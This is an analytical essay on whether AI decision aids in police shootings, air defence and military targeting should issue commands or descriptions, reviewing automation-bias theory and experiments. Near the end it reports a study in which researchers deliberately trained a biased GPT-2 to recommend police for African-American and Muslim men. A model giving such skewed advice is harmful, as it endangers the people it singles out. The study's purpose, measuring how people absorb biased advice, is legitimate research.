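# Should AI decision aids use directive language in split-second lethal-force settings?

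## What a decision aid can say, and how much time there is to use it

A decision aid is a system that informs or advises a person who still decides whether to use force. Police forces and armies use such aids, many of them built on artificial intelligence, to detect guns in camera footage, classify aircraft on radar as friendly or hostile, and rank places and people to strike. Designers must choose the words, symbols or sounds that reach the person with the weapon, including whether to only describe the situation or also name an action to take.

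The example used throughout is a police officer facing a man about eight metres away in a car park at night. The man reaches into his jacket and draws a dark object, which is either a handgun or a phone. A camera system analyses the image and sends a message to the officer's earpiece. The system could send any of four messages based on the same image and calculation.

| Form | Output in the car park | What the officer still has to settle |
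|---|---|---|
| Status information | "Object in right hand, possible handgun" | How likely a gun is, and what to do |
| Likelihood information | "Handgun, 70 per cent" | Whether 70 per cent is enough to shoot |
| Recommendation | "Recommend engage" | Whether to take the advice |
| Command | "Fire" | Whether to obey |

Status information describes the situation without naming an action. Likelihood information gives the probability that something is true, in numbers, graded words ("probably a handgun") or colours. A recommendation names an action as advice, and a command names it as an order. Directive language covers both recommendations and commands, because each names an action. "Hold fire" is also a command, and giving it by mistake may kill the officer, just as a mistaken "fire" can kill a man who is holding a phone.

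Supporters of directive language argue that officers can act faster on a command because they do not have to work out what to do from a description. Those who prefer descriptive language argue that descriptions leave officers room for judgement, which they need when the aid is wrong or has missed something in the scene.

Some of the speed may come from brevity. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the six-word status message takes about 2.4 seconds to hear, and the encounter may be over by then. The command "fire" takes a fraction of a second, but so do the descriptions "gun" and "phone". Comparing a long description with a one-word command therefore tests the effect of length as well as the effect of directive language.

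The wordings also differ in who sets the decision threshold, which is how much evidence counts as enough. Suppose the classifier puts the chance of a handgun at 70 per cent. The officer hears "recommend engage" if the designers set the cut-off for engaging at 60 per cent and "recommend hold" if they set it at 90, though the classifier's estimate is the same. Likelihood information lets the officer apply his own threshold while looking at the man, whereas directive language applies one that somebody else fixed months earlier and that the officer may never learn. Status information also depends on a cut-off, which determines when the aid says "possible handgun", but it leaves the officer to decide when to shoot.

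### The stages of automation

Automated systems are usually sorted by the four stages of work in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000): gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do more or less of the work within each stage. In the car park, a camera that finds the man's hand and enlarges it is gathering information. Labelling the object a possible handgun and adding "70 per cent" to the label are both analysis. "Recommend engage" and "fire" both belong to choosing an action. A weapon that fired without the officer would be carrying out the action, and would no longer be a decision aid.

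Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, explain the ladder with alarms. The lowest level is a master alarm, which signals only that something is wrong. The next is an alarm that identifies the problem, and above that is a system that also advises a response. The researchers built a similar ladder into a laboratory task in which engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. One version of the aid displayed a diagnosis of each fault. Another added a list of actions for the student to carry out, and the most automated version carried out the actions itself once the student confirmed them. The diagnosis corresponds to "possible handgun" and the list of actions to "recommend engage".

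This ladder puts "recommend engage" and "fire" on the same rung because it classifies systems by which tasks the machine and the person do, and ignores wording. In both cases, the machine picks one action and leaves a person to pull the trigger. This matters for interpreting the research, because a study that compares a diagnosis with a recommended action is evidence about directive language in general, but doesn't show what the imperative adds.

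Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. An officer who hears "fire" from a decision aid has to judge whether to trust the message as well as whether the man is a threat.

### Right and wrong outputs, right and wrong responses

If the man draws a handgun and the system flags it, the output is a hit. If the system gives no alert, or labels the handgun a phone, the output is a miss. If he draws a phone and the system flags a handgun, the output is a false alarm. The fourth outcome, a phone and no flag, usually goes unreported. School gun detectors have produced both hits and false alarms. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) describes one district where the system identified six real firearms and another where a similar system mistook a bag of chips for a weapon, which led to a police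 response.

Hits, misses and false alarms describe the decision aid's performance, but whether anyone dies depends on what the officer does next. The officer can err in two opposite ways.

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer shows the first kind if he shoots a man holding a phone because the earpiece reported a handgun, and the second if he relaxes because the earpiece is quiet while a real gun comes up. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways in which people follow wrong advice, and all three could happen in the car park. The officer may not look at the hand properly, because the message seems to have settled the matter. He may see something like a phone and discount it. Or he may look straight at the phone without taking it in. A message that draws his eyes to the hand might help with the failure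 to look, but it would probably do much less for an officer who has seen the phone and believes the machine anyway.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct advice. An officer shows it when he disregards a system that has correctly detected a man's handgun, perhaps because the same system raised a false alarm the week before. Ignoring a false alarm is not an error, but the officer cannot know in the moment whether the alarm he is ignoring is false.

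A useful wording would therefore be one that people follow when the system is right and overrule when it is wrong. A wording that only raised compliance would reduce errors of aversion but increase errors of bias. Whether it led to fewer deaths overall would depend on how often the system was right and on the mix of threats and harmless people. Silent misses are harder to address because there is no message to word. Wording can affect them only indirectly, through how much the officer has learned to read into silence.

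### Three time scales

People use "split-second" for decisions that differ in length by a factor of several thousand. The officer in the car park may have a fraction of a second between seeing the object and having to act. An air-defence crew has seconds to minutes. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that comes into view 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds, while an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second from 100 kilometres away takes more than six minutes. A targeting cell, the staff who select and approve targets for planned strikes, has minutes to hours.

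The officer's decision is split-second, and so is the air-defence crew's when a missile is already close. A crew with four minutes to identify an aircraft is under heavy pressure, but it faces a different kind of decision because it can check another display or make a radio call. The targeting cell's decision is not split-second in any ordinary sense, although much of the public argument in 2026 has been about targeting.

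That could change. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes an AI tool that would produce options faster, but commanders may not spend the time saved checking them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, more than 1,000 targets were struck with the help of Maven, the US military's main targeting platform. That rate, about one target every minute and a half, is for the whole force and doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target, but it explains the worry about checking. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to secure control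 over AI-enabled decisions.

Even so, commanders in a targeting cell set much of the deadline themselves, except when a target is about to move. In the car park, the time available depends on how fast the man's hand moves, and in air defence it depends on the speed of the missile. If targeting staff end up with only seconds for each target, somebody has chosen that pace, and giving them more time may help more than improving the aid's wording.

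Evidence gathered on one time scale may therefore not apply to another. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always carry over to other kinds, and the same caution applies to time scales. To verify most diagnoses, the students in the life-support task had to open between two and four readings, each with a mouse click and each visible for ten seconds. A student who accepted a wrong diagnosis without opening them had skipped a check they could have made. The officer's only check is to look at the hand, which he is presumably doing already. Findings about skipped checks are thus a fair guide to how people work in a targeting cell, but a poor guide to the officer's situation in the car park.

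If a command saves an officer half a second, that could decide whether he lives, but half a second makes no difference to targeting staff who have ten minutes. The officer is also in danger, which targeting staff usually are not, and fear may change how he hears any message.

People who follow wrong advice when they have time to check it would plausibly do no better in a hurry, but this isn't certain. An officer watching a man's hand might not take in the advice from his earpiece at all, in which case advice, good or bad, would have less effect than studies of slower settings suggest.

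### What aids in service put out in 2026

Gun-detection cameras mostly supply status information. Police in Dover, Delaware, plan to use AI to flag possible firearms on the city's cameras (Dane, *Dover Police Department plans AI gun detection system for city camera network*). Chicago's Navy Pier already has an AI gun detector, which may join a wider city pilot (CBS News, *Chicago public safety technology pilot program could include AI-powered gun detection system*).

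Air-defence systems automate later stages. The Patriot missile system has both automatic and semiautomatic engagement modes. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships against missiles at close range, can search, evaluate, track and engage with no human involvement, according to General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' page for the *20mm M61A1 Gatling Gun*, which Phalanx uses. Phalanx is not a decision aid in that mode, but it is in manual mode, where the operator fires after the system has identified the target as a threat and displayed a "recommend fire" indication. This fielded weapon therefore uses directive language about lethal force, phrased as a recommendation.

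Targeting software mixes status information with recommendations. Maven provides status information by combining radar, satellite, drone and other data into what a Pentagon official, cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, called a "common operating picture". According to a Washington Post report relayed by Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, Maven running with the AI model Claude also made recommendations before the first strikes on Iran, proposing hundreds of targets, ranking them and giving their coordinates. Maven has more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

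Israel's Lavender system gives each person in its database a risk score, which is likelihood information, then ranks them and flags the highest scorers for possible lethal action. Wood and colleagues describe the system but note that public knowledge of it comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings, tunnels and other structures. Israel has played it down as a sort of glorified spreadsheet, but a spreadsheet that puts a building at the top of a list of things to strike still identifies an action, even if the word "recommend" never appears on the screen.

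No public source documents a fielded aid that judges a person or an aircraft to be a threat and then orders a human to fire. On the public record, the "fire" in the officer's earpiece is therefore hypothetical, although "possible handgun" and "recommend fire" both have counterparts in service. The closest wording is probably the "SHOOT" cue on the F/A-18 fighter's head-up display, but that cue means only that a target the pilot has already selected is within the missile's launch limits, not that the target is hostile. Militaries keep much about their displays secret, so a true command may exist.

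## How advice changes the decision to fire

A message in the earpiece might help an officer tell a gun from a phone, or it might just make him readier to shoot whatever the suspect is holding. Either change would help him stop more armed suspects in time, but the second would also lead him to kill more people holding phones. Psychologists separate the two effects with signal detection theory, a method from the 1940s for analysing decisions made on noisy evidence. A newer model, drift diffusion, also accounts for how long the decision takes.

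### Skill and readiness to shoot

Signal detection theory treats what the officer sees as a single impression of how much the object in the person's hand looks like a gun. Guns give stronger impressions than phones on average, but the impressions overlap, especially at night. The officer shoots if the impression is stronger than some cut-off.

Let H be the share of armed men he shoots and F the share of unarmed men he shoots. For an aid, H and F are the shares it flags. Two formulas then describe his performance:

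d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1. The first quantity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well he tells guns from phones. The second, the criterion c, measures his decision threshold. A c of zero is neutral, a negative c means he shoots readily, and a positive c means he holds back.

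Suppose an officer shoots 84 of every 100 armed men and 16 of every 100 unarmed men. His d' is 2 and his c is 0. His partner shoots 93 and 31. The partner's d' is also about 2, so he is no better at recognising a gun, but his c is about −0.5, so he misses far fewer threats and shoots nearly twice as many unarmed men. Wording that only lowered the first officer's c would shift his error rates toward his partner's. To reduce both kinds of error, an aid has to raise the d' of the officer and machine working together.

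### How sure is sure enough

Where the cut-off should sit depends on how bad each error is. Call the cost of a wrongful shot C_FA and the cost of a missed threat C_miss, and let p be the probability that the man is armed. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Firing is the cheaper choice only if

p > C_FA/(C_FA + C_miss)

If a wrongful shot is four times as bad as a missed threat, the officer needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that the person is a threat before firing, compared with more than 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad.

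The rule is crude because it treats shooting an armed man as harmless and leaves out the options of stepping behind a car or shouting a warning. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) uses a fuller version that assigns a value to all four outcomes, including the two correct ones.

Researchers who study shooting decisions have to assign a value to each outcome. In the standard laboratory game, described in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017), a player sees a man holding an object and presses "shoot" or "don't shoot". Shooting an armed man earns 10 points and sparing an unarmed one earns 5. Shooting an unarmed man loses 20 points, and failing to shoot an armed one loses 40. Compared with the right choice, a wrongful shot leaves the player 25 points worse off and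 a miss 50, so a player trying to score the most points should shoot whenever the chance of a gun is above one third. A police department that considered a wrongful shot twice as bad as a miss, rather than half as bad, would set that threshold at 67 per cent.

Designers who set the cut-off for "fire" or "recommend engage" are therefore making a judgement about this ratio, even if they don't realise it. An officer who hears "handgun, 70 per cent" makes that judgement himself. He would hold fire under the four-to-one ratio but shoot under the game's payoffs.

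A frightened officer left to weigh a missed threat against a wrongful shot may strike a balance the public would reject, because a missed threat mostly harms him while a wrongful shot mostly harms the man in front of him. A department could instead decide the balance openly and build it into the command, but the officer would hear only the command. If he hears "hold fire" while he is fairly sure he can see a gun, he can't tell whether the system detected a phone or detected the same gun and applied a stricter standard. He may well conclude that the system is faulty.

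### What an alert is worth

The probability that a flagged person is armed depends on both the aid's accuracy and how common weapons are among the people it monitors. Suppose an aid monitors 1,000 encounters, flagging 90 per cent of armed people and wrongly flagging 10 per cent of unarmed people.

| Share of people armed | Armed people flagged | Unarmed people flagged | Chance of a weapon, given an alert |
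|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% |
| 30% | 270 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 79% |

Where one person in twenty is armed, an officer who fired at every alert would shoot about two unarmed people for each armed one. Where 30 per cent are armed, 79 per cent of alerts are right, just short of the 80 per cent that the four-to-one ratio requires, so an aid built on that ratio would have to display "hold fire". If the designers had chosen 3.5 to one, the threshold would be 78 per cent and the aid would display "fire" for the same alert.

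Better cameras would help, but how much better they need to be depends on how many people are armed. If 30 per cent are armed, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to 9.6 would lift an alert above the 80 per cent threshold. If only 5 per cent are armed, the rate would have to fall to about 1.2 per cent.

A displayed probability depends on the same assumption about how common weapons are, which the officer has no way to check in the moment. If engineers tuned the aid on encounters in which 30 per cent of people were armed and a city then used it where 5 per cent were, the aid would show 79 per cent when the true probability was 32 per cent.

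### Adding the officer's own eyes

So far the alert has been the only evidence, but the officer can also see the hand. Before either is considered, the odds of a weapon are 3 to 7, because 30 per cent of people are armed. The aid flags armed people nine times as often as unarmed people, so an alert raises the odds to 27 to 7. The four-to-one ratio sets the threshold for firing at 28 to 7. After an alert, the officer should therefore fire if what he sees is slightly more likely with a gun than with a phone, and hold fire if it is more likely with a phone. If the aid stays silent, the odds fall to 1 to 21, and he should fire only if what he sees is at least 84 times as likely with a gun as with a phone.

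Meyer and Kuchar show that the proper gap between these two standards depends only on how good the aid is, not on the user's eyesight or how bad each kind of mistake would be. For this aid, the standard after silence should always be 81 times as strict as the standard after an alert, which is a very large adjustment to make in half a second. The figure also holds only if the aid and the officer make their mistakes independently, which may well not be true in the car park. If both the camera and the officer misread a dark phone at a certain angle, the alert adds much less evidence than the calculation implies.

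Even ideal use of an aid brings modest gains. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best d' that a person and an aid that gives yes-or-no alerts can reach together. If each has a d' of 1, together they reach about 1.3. If the aid's d' is only 0.5, the same person reaches 1.08 with it. If the aid's d' is 2, they reach 2.06, barely better than the aid alone. In a related analysis of weapon systems, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) find that the human share in causing outcomes is often low even when people keep major functions.

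Giving the aid the wrong weight can more than cancel these gains. Someone who trusts a weak aid too much may do worse than they would alone, and someone who trusts an excellent aid too little may do worse than the aid would alone. In Meyer and Kuchar's review of earlier experiments, people mostly gave aids too little weight. They shifted their criterion in the right direction when the consequences of errors, base rates or alerts changed, but not far enough, which researchers call "sluggish beta". In one study, however, people who listened for a faint sound with the help of a visual cue seemed to listen less when the cue was highly reliable, although the sound was still the better evidence.

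### Evidence that builds up over time

Signal detection theory assumes the officer takes one look and decides. It doesn't model how long he takes, which is a serious gap when the decision is split-second. The drift diffusion model treats the decision as a running total that starts at a point z, between 0 and an upper boundary a. Each instant of looking moves the total up towards "fire" or down towards "don't fire". The average movement is the drift, v, which is positive if the evidence favours a gun and negative if it favours a harmless object. Random noise, s, makes the path jagged. The officer fires if the total reaches a and holds if it reaches 0. A larger a means he wants more evidence before doing either.

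The probability that he fires is

P(fire) = (1 − e^(−2vz/s²))/(1 − e^(−2va/s²))

Advice might move the starting point of this process, so that he is closer to firing before he has seen the hand. It might change the drift, so that the same phone looks more like a gun. It might also change the threshold a, making him quicker or slower to decide whether to fire.

The table below is for an unarmed man, with v = −1 and s = 1. A neutral start is halfway between the boundaries, and a start moved towards firing is 70 per cent of the way up (z = 0.7 when a is 1, and 1.4 when a is 2). The last column keeps the neutral start but halves the drift to −0.5, as though a false alert had made the phone look less like a phone.

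| Evidence required | Wrongful firing, neutral start | Start moved towards firing | Drift weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 27% | 48% | 38% |
| a = 2 | 12% | 29% | 27% |

These figures illustrate how the model behaves. Nobody measured them, and no real officer has a known v of −1.

Time pressure affects the threshold, a. With a neutral start, doubling a from 1 to 2 more than triples the model's average decision time, from 0.23 to 0.76 units. People who have to answer quickly must therefore settle for less evidence, and fitted values from the shooting game show that they do. In the four datasets that Pleskac and colleagues analysed, the threshold was 1.36 when players had 850 milliseconds, 1.10 with 750, and about 1.0 in the two studies with 630. Different people took part in each study, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the threshold is lower when players have less time, as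 the model predicts.

A hurried officer thus shoots more unarmed men than a patient one, with or without advice. In the example, a mistaken push towards firing raises the hurried officer's rate from 27 to 48 per cent and more than doubles the patient officer's, from 12 to 29 per cent. The patient officer would be better protected if the push were a fixed size instead of growing with his threshold. If it moved his starting point 0.2 from neutral, the same distance as the hurried officer's, his rate would rise only to 19 per cent.

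Extra time is less useful against advice that changes the drift. Moving from a = 1 to a = 2 only cuts wrongful firing from 38 per cent to 27 per cent, because the advice biases each additional look too. If the officer gives the message more weight than what he sees, the drift changes sign, and looking longer makes wrongful firing more likely. With v at +0.2, it rises from 55 per cent to 60 per cent as a doubles from 1 to 2.

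Something close to that may happen with very reliable machines. *Automated decision aids* (2023) reports a study in which people judged whether aircraft were on course to come too close together, with an aid that was right either 75 or 95 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted a model of the same family and found that people treated the 75 per cent aid mainly as an adviser, but added the 95 per cent aid's advice directly to the evidence, as if it were part of what they saw. People who got the answer right despite wrong advice were slower than people working without an aid. A delay that is usually safe in air traffic control could get the officer killed.

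### A message that the suspect is armed

The closest test of these ideas in a shooting task is Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac's *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (2018). The researchers used on-screen messages to simulate what a police dispatcher tells an officer on the way to a call. On each trial, participants read a description such as "The suspect is an armed Black male" or "The suspect is a Black male" for two seconds. They then saw a few empty street scenes, followed by a man holding a handgun or a harmless object, and had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". The race given was always correct. The word "armed" appeared on half the trials and was right 75 per cent of the time. When it was missing, a quarter of the men had guns. The researchers told participants that the weapon information would generally, but not always, be correct.

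In the terms used here, "armed" is status information, although it came from no machine that participants knew of. It still moved their decisions a long way. The first study, with 102 students and 51 officers, found the pattern, and the third repeated it with 118 students and 100 officers, about half of whom received messages. These are the error rates from the third study:

| Error | Message said "armed" | No mention of a weapon |
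|---|---|---|
| Officers shot an unarmed man | 21.7% | 13.3% |
| Officers did not shoot an armed man | 14.5% | 25.0% |
| Students shot an unarmed man | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Students did not shoot an armed man | 18.9% | 32.9% |

The right-hand column is not a neutral baseline, because the students could learn that no mention of a weapon usually meant no weapon. When they played without any messages, they shot 20.7 per cent of unarmed men and failed to shoot 24.0 per cent of armed ones. Compared with that, a false "armed" led them to shoot many more unarmed men, and a missing "armed" led them to overlook more real guns, much as an officer might relax when his earpiece is quiet.

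The message made officers more willing to shoot but no better at telling guns from other objects. Applied to the officers' rates, the signal detection formulas give a d' (sensitivity) of about 1.8 in both columns, while c (the threshold for shooting) falls from about 0.22 to −0.14.

Judged by the total number of errors, the students trusted the message too little. Their overall error rate, weighted by how often each case arose, was about 22 per cent, almost the same as without messages. A person with the same unaided d' who used the message to make as few errors as possible would have had a rate of about 17 per cent. But because the message was right only three times in four, that person would have shot 48 per cent of the unarmed men whom it called armed, compared with the students' 29 per cent. This standard counts every error equally, so anyone who thinks wrongful shootings are worse than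 other errors has reason to prefer the students' restraint.

### Which part of the decision moved

In both studies, students and officers started slightly further from shooting after an "armed" message than after one that gave only race and sex, the opposite of what Johnson and colleagues expected. The drift did change in the expected direction. A correct "armed" message made evidence build faster towards shooting, and a false one weakened the evidence from harmless objects. This effect outweighed the more cautious start.

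The researchers suspected that participants had overcorrected. Because they knew the message was sometimes wrong and did not want to shoot an unarmed man, they may have been biased against it before the picture appeared. Several officers and students said they had tried to ignore the messages, but the error rates show that they failed. The researchers also suggest that the word "armed" may have changed what participants looked for. Instead of asking what the man was holding, those who had read it may have asked whether he was holding a gun, and so looked for signs that he was. The experiment did not test either explanation, but the second would matter for wording, since "possible handgun" might prompt the same one-sided search.

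The odd result for the starting point made the researchers wonder whether the model was measuring what it should, so they varied the scoring in the second study. The 102 students played one round with scoring that rewarded shooting and another with scoring that discouraged it. The best policy was to shoot when the chance of a gun was above 17 per cent in the first case and above 83 per cent in the second. The starting point moved towards shooting when shooting was rewarded, as it should have, but the drift moved as well. Wrongful shootings fell from 39 per cent when the scoring favoured shooting to 21 per cent when it didn't, while misses rose from 19 to 40 per cent.

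Those changes are large, but they are only about a fifth of the shift in c that would have earned the most points, which is another case of sluggish beta. This is a decent argument for commands. Telling officers that a wrongful shot is much worse than a miss may shift their behaviour only part of the way, whereas a command can be based on the full chosen ratio. But the command would have its full effect only on officers who obeyed it, including when it was wrong.

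Johnson and colleagues were mainly interested in race, and the messages seemed to reduce racial bias. Without them, students shot 23 per cent of unarmed Black men and 18 per cent of unarmed white men, a difference that disappeared when students received the messages. Officers who got no messages started closer to shooting when the man was Black, but their shootings showed no significant bias, partly because they required more evidence than the students did. In a simulation based on the officers' data, the researchers kept this starting bias fixed and raised the amount of evidence required to shoot, and the bias's effect on shootings shrank until it disappeared. This supports the idea that time and caution can offset a biased start. The researchers expected bias to appear in officers' shootings if the officers were more biased and more rushed.

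*Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*, a newer and more realistic study, places the effects at different stages of the decision. In it, 659 Milwaukee officers used a realistic handgun to respond to video scenarios. The type of scenario and the suspect's behaviour had the largest influence, changing how inclined officers were to shoot at the outset. Race affected how evidence built up once the object was visible. Context can evidently change a trained officer's initial inclination to shoot, even though the word "armed" on a screen did not change it in the expected direction.

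The timing of the message probably matters. Johnson's participants had it before the man appeared, so they could brace themselves against it. A camera system in the car park would give its message while the man was drawing, when the officer was already weighing what he saw. The message could hardly change the officer's initial leaning at that point. It would have to count as evidence or change how much more evidence he needed, and he would have no time to brace himself against it.

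### Recommendations and the evidence people ask for

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested advice closer to what an AI aid would give, but on a task much less like shooting. In the study, 290 people in the UK judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of which were included to mislead. One group worked alone. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation that was prepared with the language model GPT-4 and was right 70 per cent of the time. Of these three, one saw only the recommendation, one also got an explanation with signs of uncertainty, and one could also explore alternative readings. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but got no recommendation. Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without.

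Neither accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion, c, did. Compared with people working alone, c was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, 0.34 lower with an explanation added and 0.21 lower with alternatives to explore. It did not change significantly in the group that got evidence without a recommendation. For the officer with a d' of 2 and a neutral criterion, a drop of 0.19 would raise wrongful shootings from 16 to 21 per cent and cut misses from 16 to 12 per cent. If the two kinds of case were equally common, his overall accuracy would hardly change, so a test that counted only correct answers would not detect the shift.

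The explanation was meant to help people judge the advice, but the group that received it showed the largest shift. Attaching reasons to "recommend engage" may therefore not make it safer, and no one would have time to read them in a split-second encounter.

People who knew more about this kind of puzzle had a higher d', but their knowledge did not predict c. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, which goes a little further than their results support. The participants were members of the public, and the lack of a relationship between knowledge and c does not show that recommendations shifted experts and novices equally. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that expertise alone would protect an officer from being swayed by a recommendation.

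Calling the shift a bias is also debatable. People working alone were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a c of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved them towards neutral. Whether that is an improvement depends on the consequences of false alarms and misses, and in a word puzzle both have almost no consequences.

Benk and Miller interpret the lower c as a lower standard of evidence, but a lower c alone doesn't establish that. Johnson's officers also had a lower c after an "armed" message, and in the diffusion model the change was in the drift, meaning that they saw the object differently. Perhaps the puzzle-solvers kept their standards and counted the recommendation as one more piece of evidence. A reminder to be careful might help an officer who has lowered his standards, but it is less likely to help one who mistakes a phone for a gun, because he believes he is already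 being careful.

The puzzles took people between 29 and 49 seconds on average, compared with about half a second in the shooting game. The recommendation was also a judgement about whether a theme was present, so it was closer to "handgun" than to "fire". Johnson's messages described the suspect and never told anyone to shoot. Both studies therefore show that a machine's or a dispatcher's judgement can shift the balance between wrongful shots and missed threats even when nobody names an action. Neither study measures the added effect of the word "fire".

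## Experiments that compare commands with descriptions

Since 1990, several teams have run experiments in which an aid described the situation to some people and named an action for others, and they made the aid wrong on some trials. These experiments are closer to the choice between "possible handgun" and "recommend engage" than Johnson's dispatch messages or Benk and Miller's word puzzles are. Researchers in this field often call any display that names an action a "command", even when it reads as advice. None of the experiments below compares advice such as "recommend engage" with an order such as "fire".

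### Aircraft, ice and artillery

In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury had people identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task and decide whether to engage them. Participants received status information about an aircraft's identity, a recommendation about whether to engage it, both, or no help. All three kinds of help improved performance by about the same amount when they were correct. When they were wrong, the people who had only status information did least badly. An officer who heard "handgun, fire" might therefore be little better protected from a system error than one who heard only "fire".

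Sarter and Schroeder (2001) ran a similar comparison in a flight simulator. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, but the two stalls need nearly opposite recoveries, so a pilot who misjudges where the ice is can make things worse. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the experiment as part of a wider project. Twenty-seven commercial pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 landing approaches: eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. One group had no aid, the second had a display showing where the ice was, and the third had a display showing what to do about it. The aids were right 70 per cent of the time. The simulator moved and reproduced the shaking of the airframe or controls that real ice causes.

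Compared with having no aid, both displays improved pilots' performance when the information was accurate and worsened it when the information was inaccurate. Pilots stalled 30 per cent of the time without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. Those figures combine the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information was especially harmful when it came as a command or when the icing was of an unfamiliar kind. They concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

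The stall rates also raise the question of whether these pilots should have had an aid at all. If the aid is right 70 per cent of the time, the average stall rate is about 39 per cent, which is higher than without the aid. The aid would have had to be right about 83 per cent of the time to match the rate without it, assuming that pilots followed it just as closely. But they would probably follow a more reliable aid more closely, so each of its mistakes would be more likely to cause a stall.

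*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, provides some evidence of that. In a "sensor to shooter" simulation, 18 participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could engage them. One kind of decision support organised the relevant information. The other three proposed engagements, ranging from a ranked list of options to a single best choice. The support was right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other.

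Correct support made participants faster than they were unaided. When the 80 per cent reliable support was wrong, accuracy fell further with all three kinds of proposal than with the information display. When the 60 per cent reliable support was wrong, accuracy also suffered with the information display. Plausibly, people keep checking proposals that are often wrong and stop checking those that are usually right. If so, directive language adds the most harm per error in the most accurate systems. But the study had only 18 participants, so the difference between the two reliability levels could be partly due to chance.

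### How reliable a command would have to be

The three experiments suggest a trade-off between what a command gains when the aid is right and what it costs when the aid is wrong. Let r be the probability that a message is right. Compared with a description, suppose a command prevents g more bad outcomes per 100 right messages and causes h more per 100 wrong ones. The command is the better choice only if

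r > h/(g + h)

If g is 5 and h is 20, which are invented values, the command needs to be right more than 80 per cent of the time. If the extra harm is wrongful shootings, the extra benefit is fewer missed threats, and a wrongful shooting counts as four times as bad as a missed threat, h becomes 80 and the requirement rises to 94 per cent. The alert in the earlier worked example would not justify the command under either requirement, because it was right 79 per cent of the time where three people in ten were armed and 32 per cent of the time where one in twenty was.

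The case for commands depends on g, the extra benefit of a command over a description when the aid is correct. None of these experiments measured g for a shooting. Crocoll and Coury found that status information and recommendations helped about equally when correct, which puts g near zero. In that case, an imperfect aid should not give commands, because a description helps about as much when the aid is right and does less harm when it is wrong. Supporters of commands can reply that g is small only when people have time to work out the action themselves. An officer with half a second to act might understand a description too late to use it, so g could be large.

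### Police or medical help

The largest of these experiments is also the closest to ordinary policing, although it had no time limit. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts online. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it indicated that he was Muslim.

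Some participants worked without advice. The others had help from one of two versions of a language model, GPT-2. One version was even-handed, and the researchers had trained the other, with only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some of those with help read recommendations such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others instead saw the flag "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence".

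Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. After biased recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For non-experts, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. Participants who saw biased flags showed no significant disparity by race or religion.

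Adam and colleagues also measured how closely people followed the advice. The odds ratios below compare the odds of calling the police when the model pointed to the police with the odds when it didn't. A ratio of 1 means the advice made no difference.

| Who decided | Form of advice | Even-handed model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Recommendation | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Clinicians | Flag | 1.57 | 0.87 |
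| Non-experts | Recommendation | 2.87 | 3.82 |
| Non-experts | Flag | 1.18 | 0.99 |

If a clinician calls the police in 40 per cent of cases when the model doesn't point to calling them, an odds ratio of 2.82 means the clinician would call in 65 per cent of cases when it does. An odds ratio of 1.57 would mean 51 per cent.

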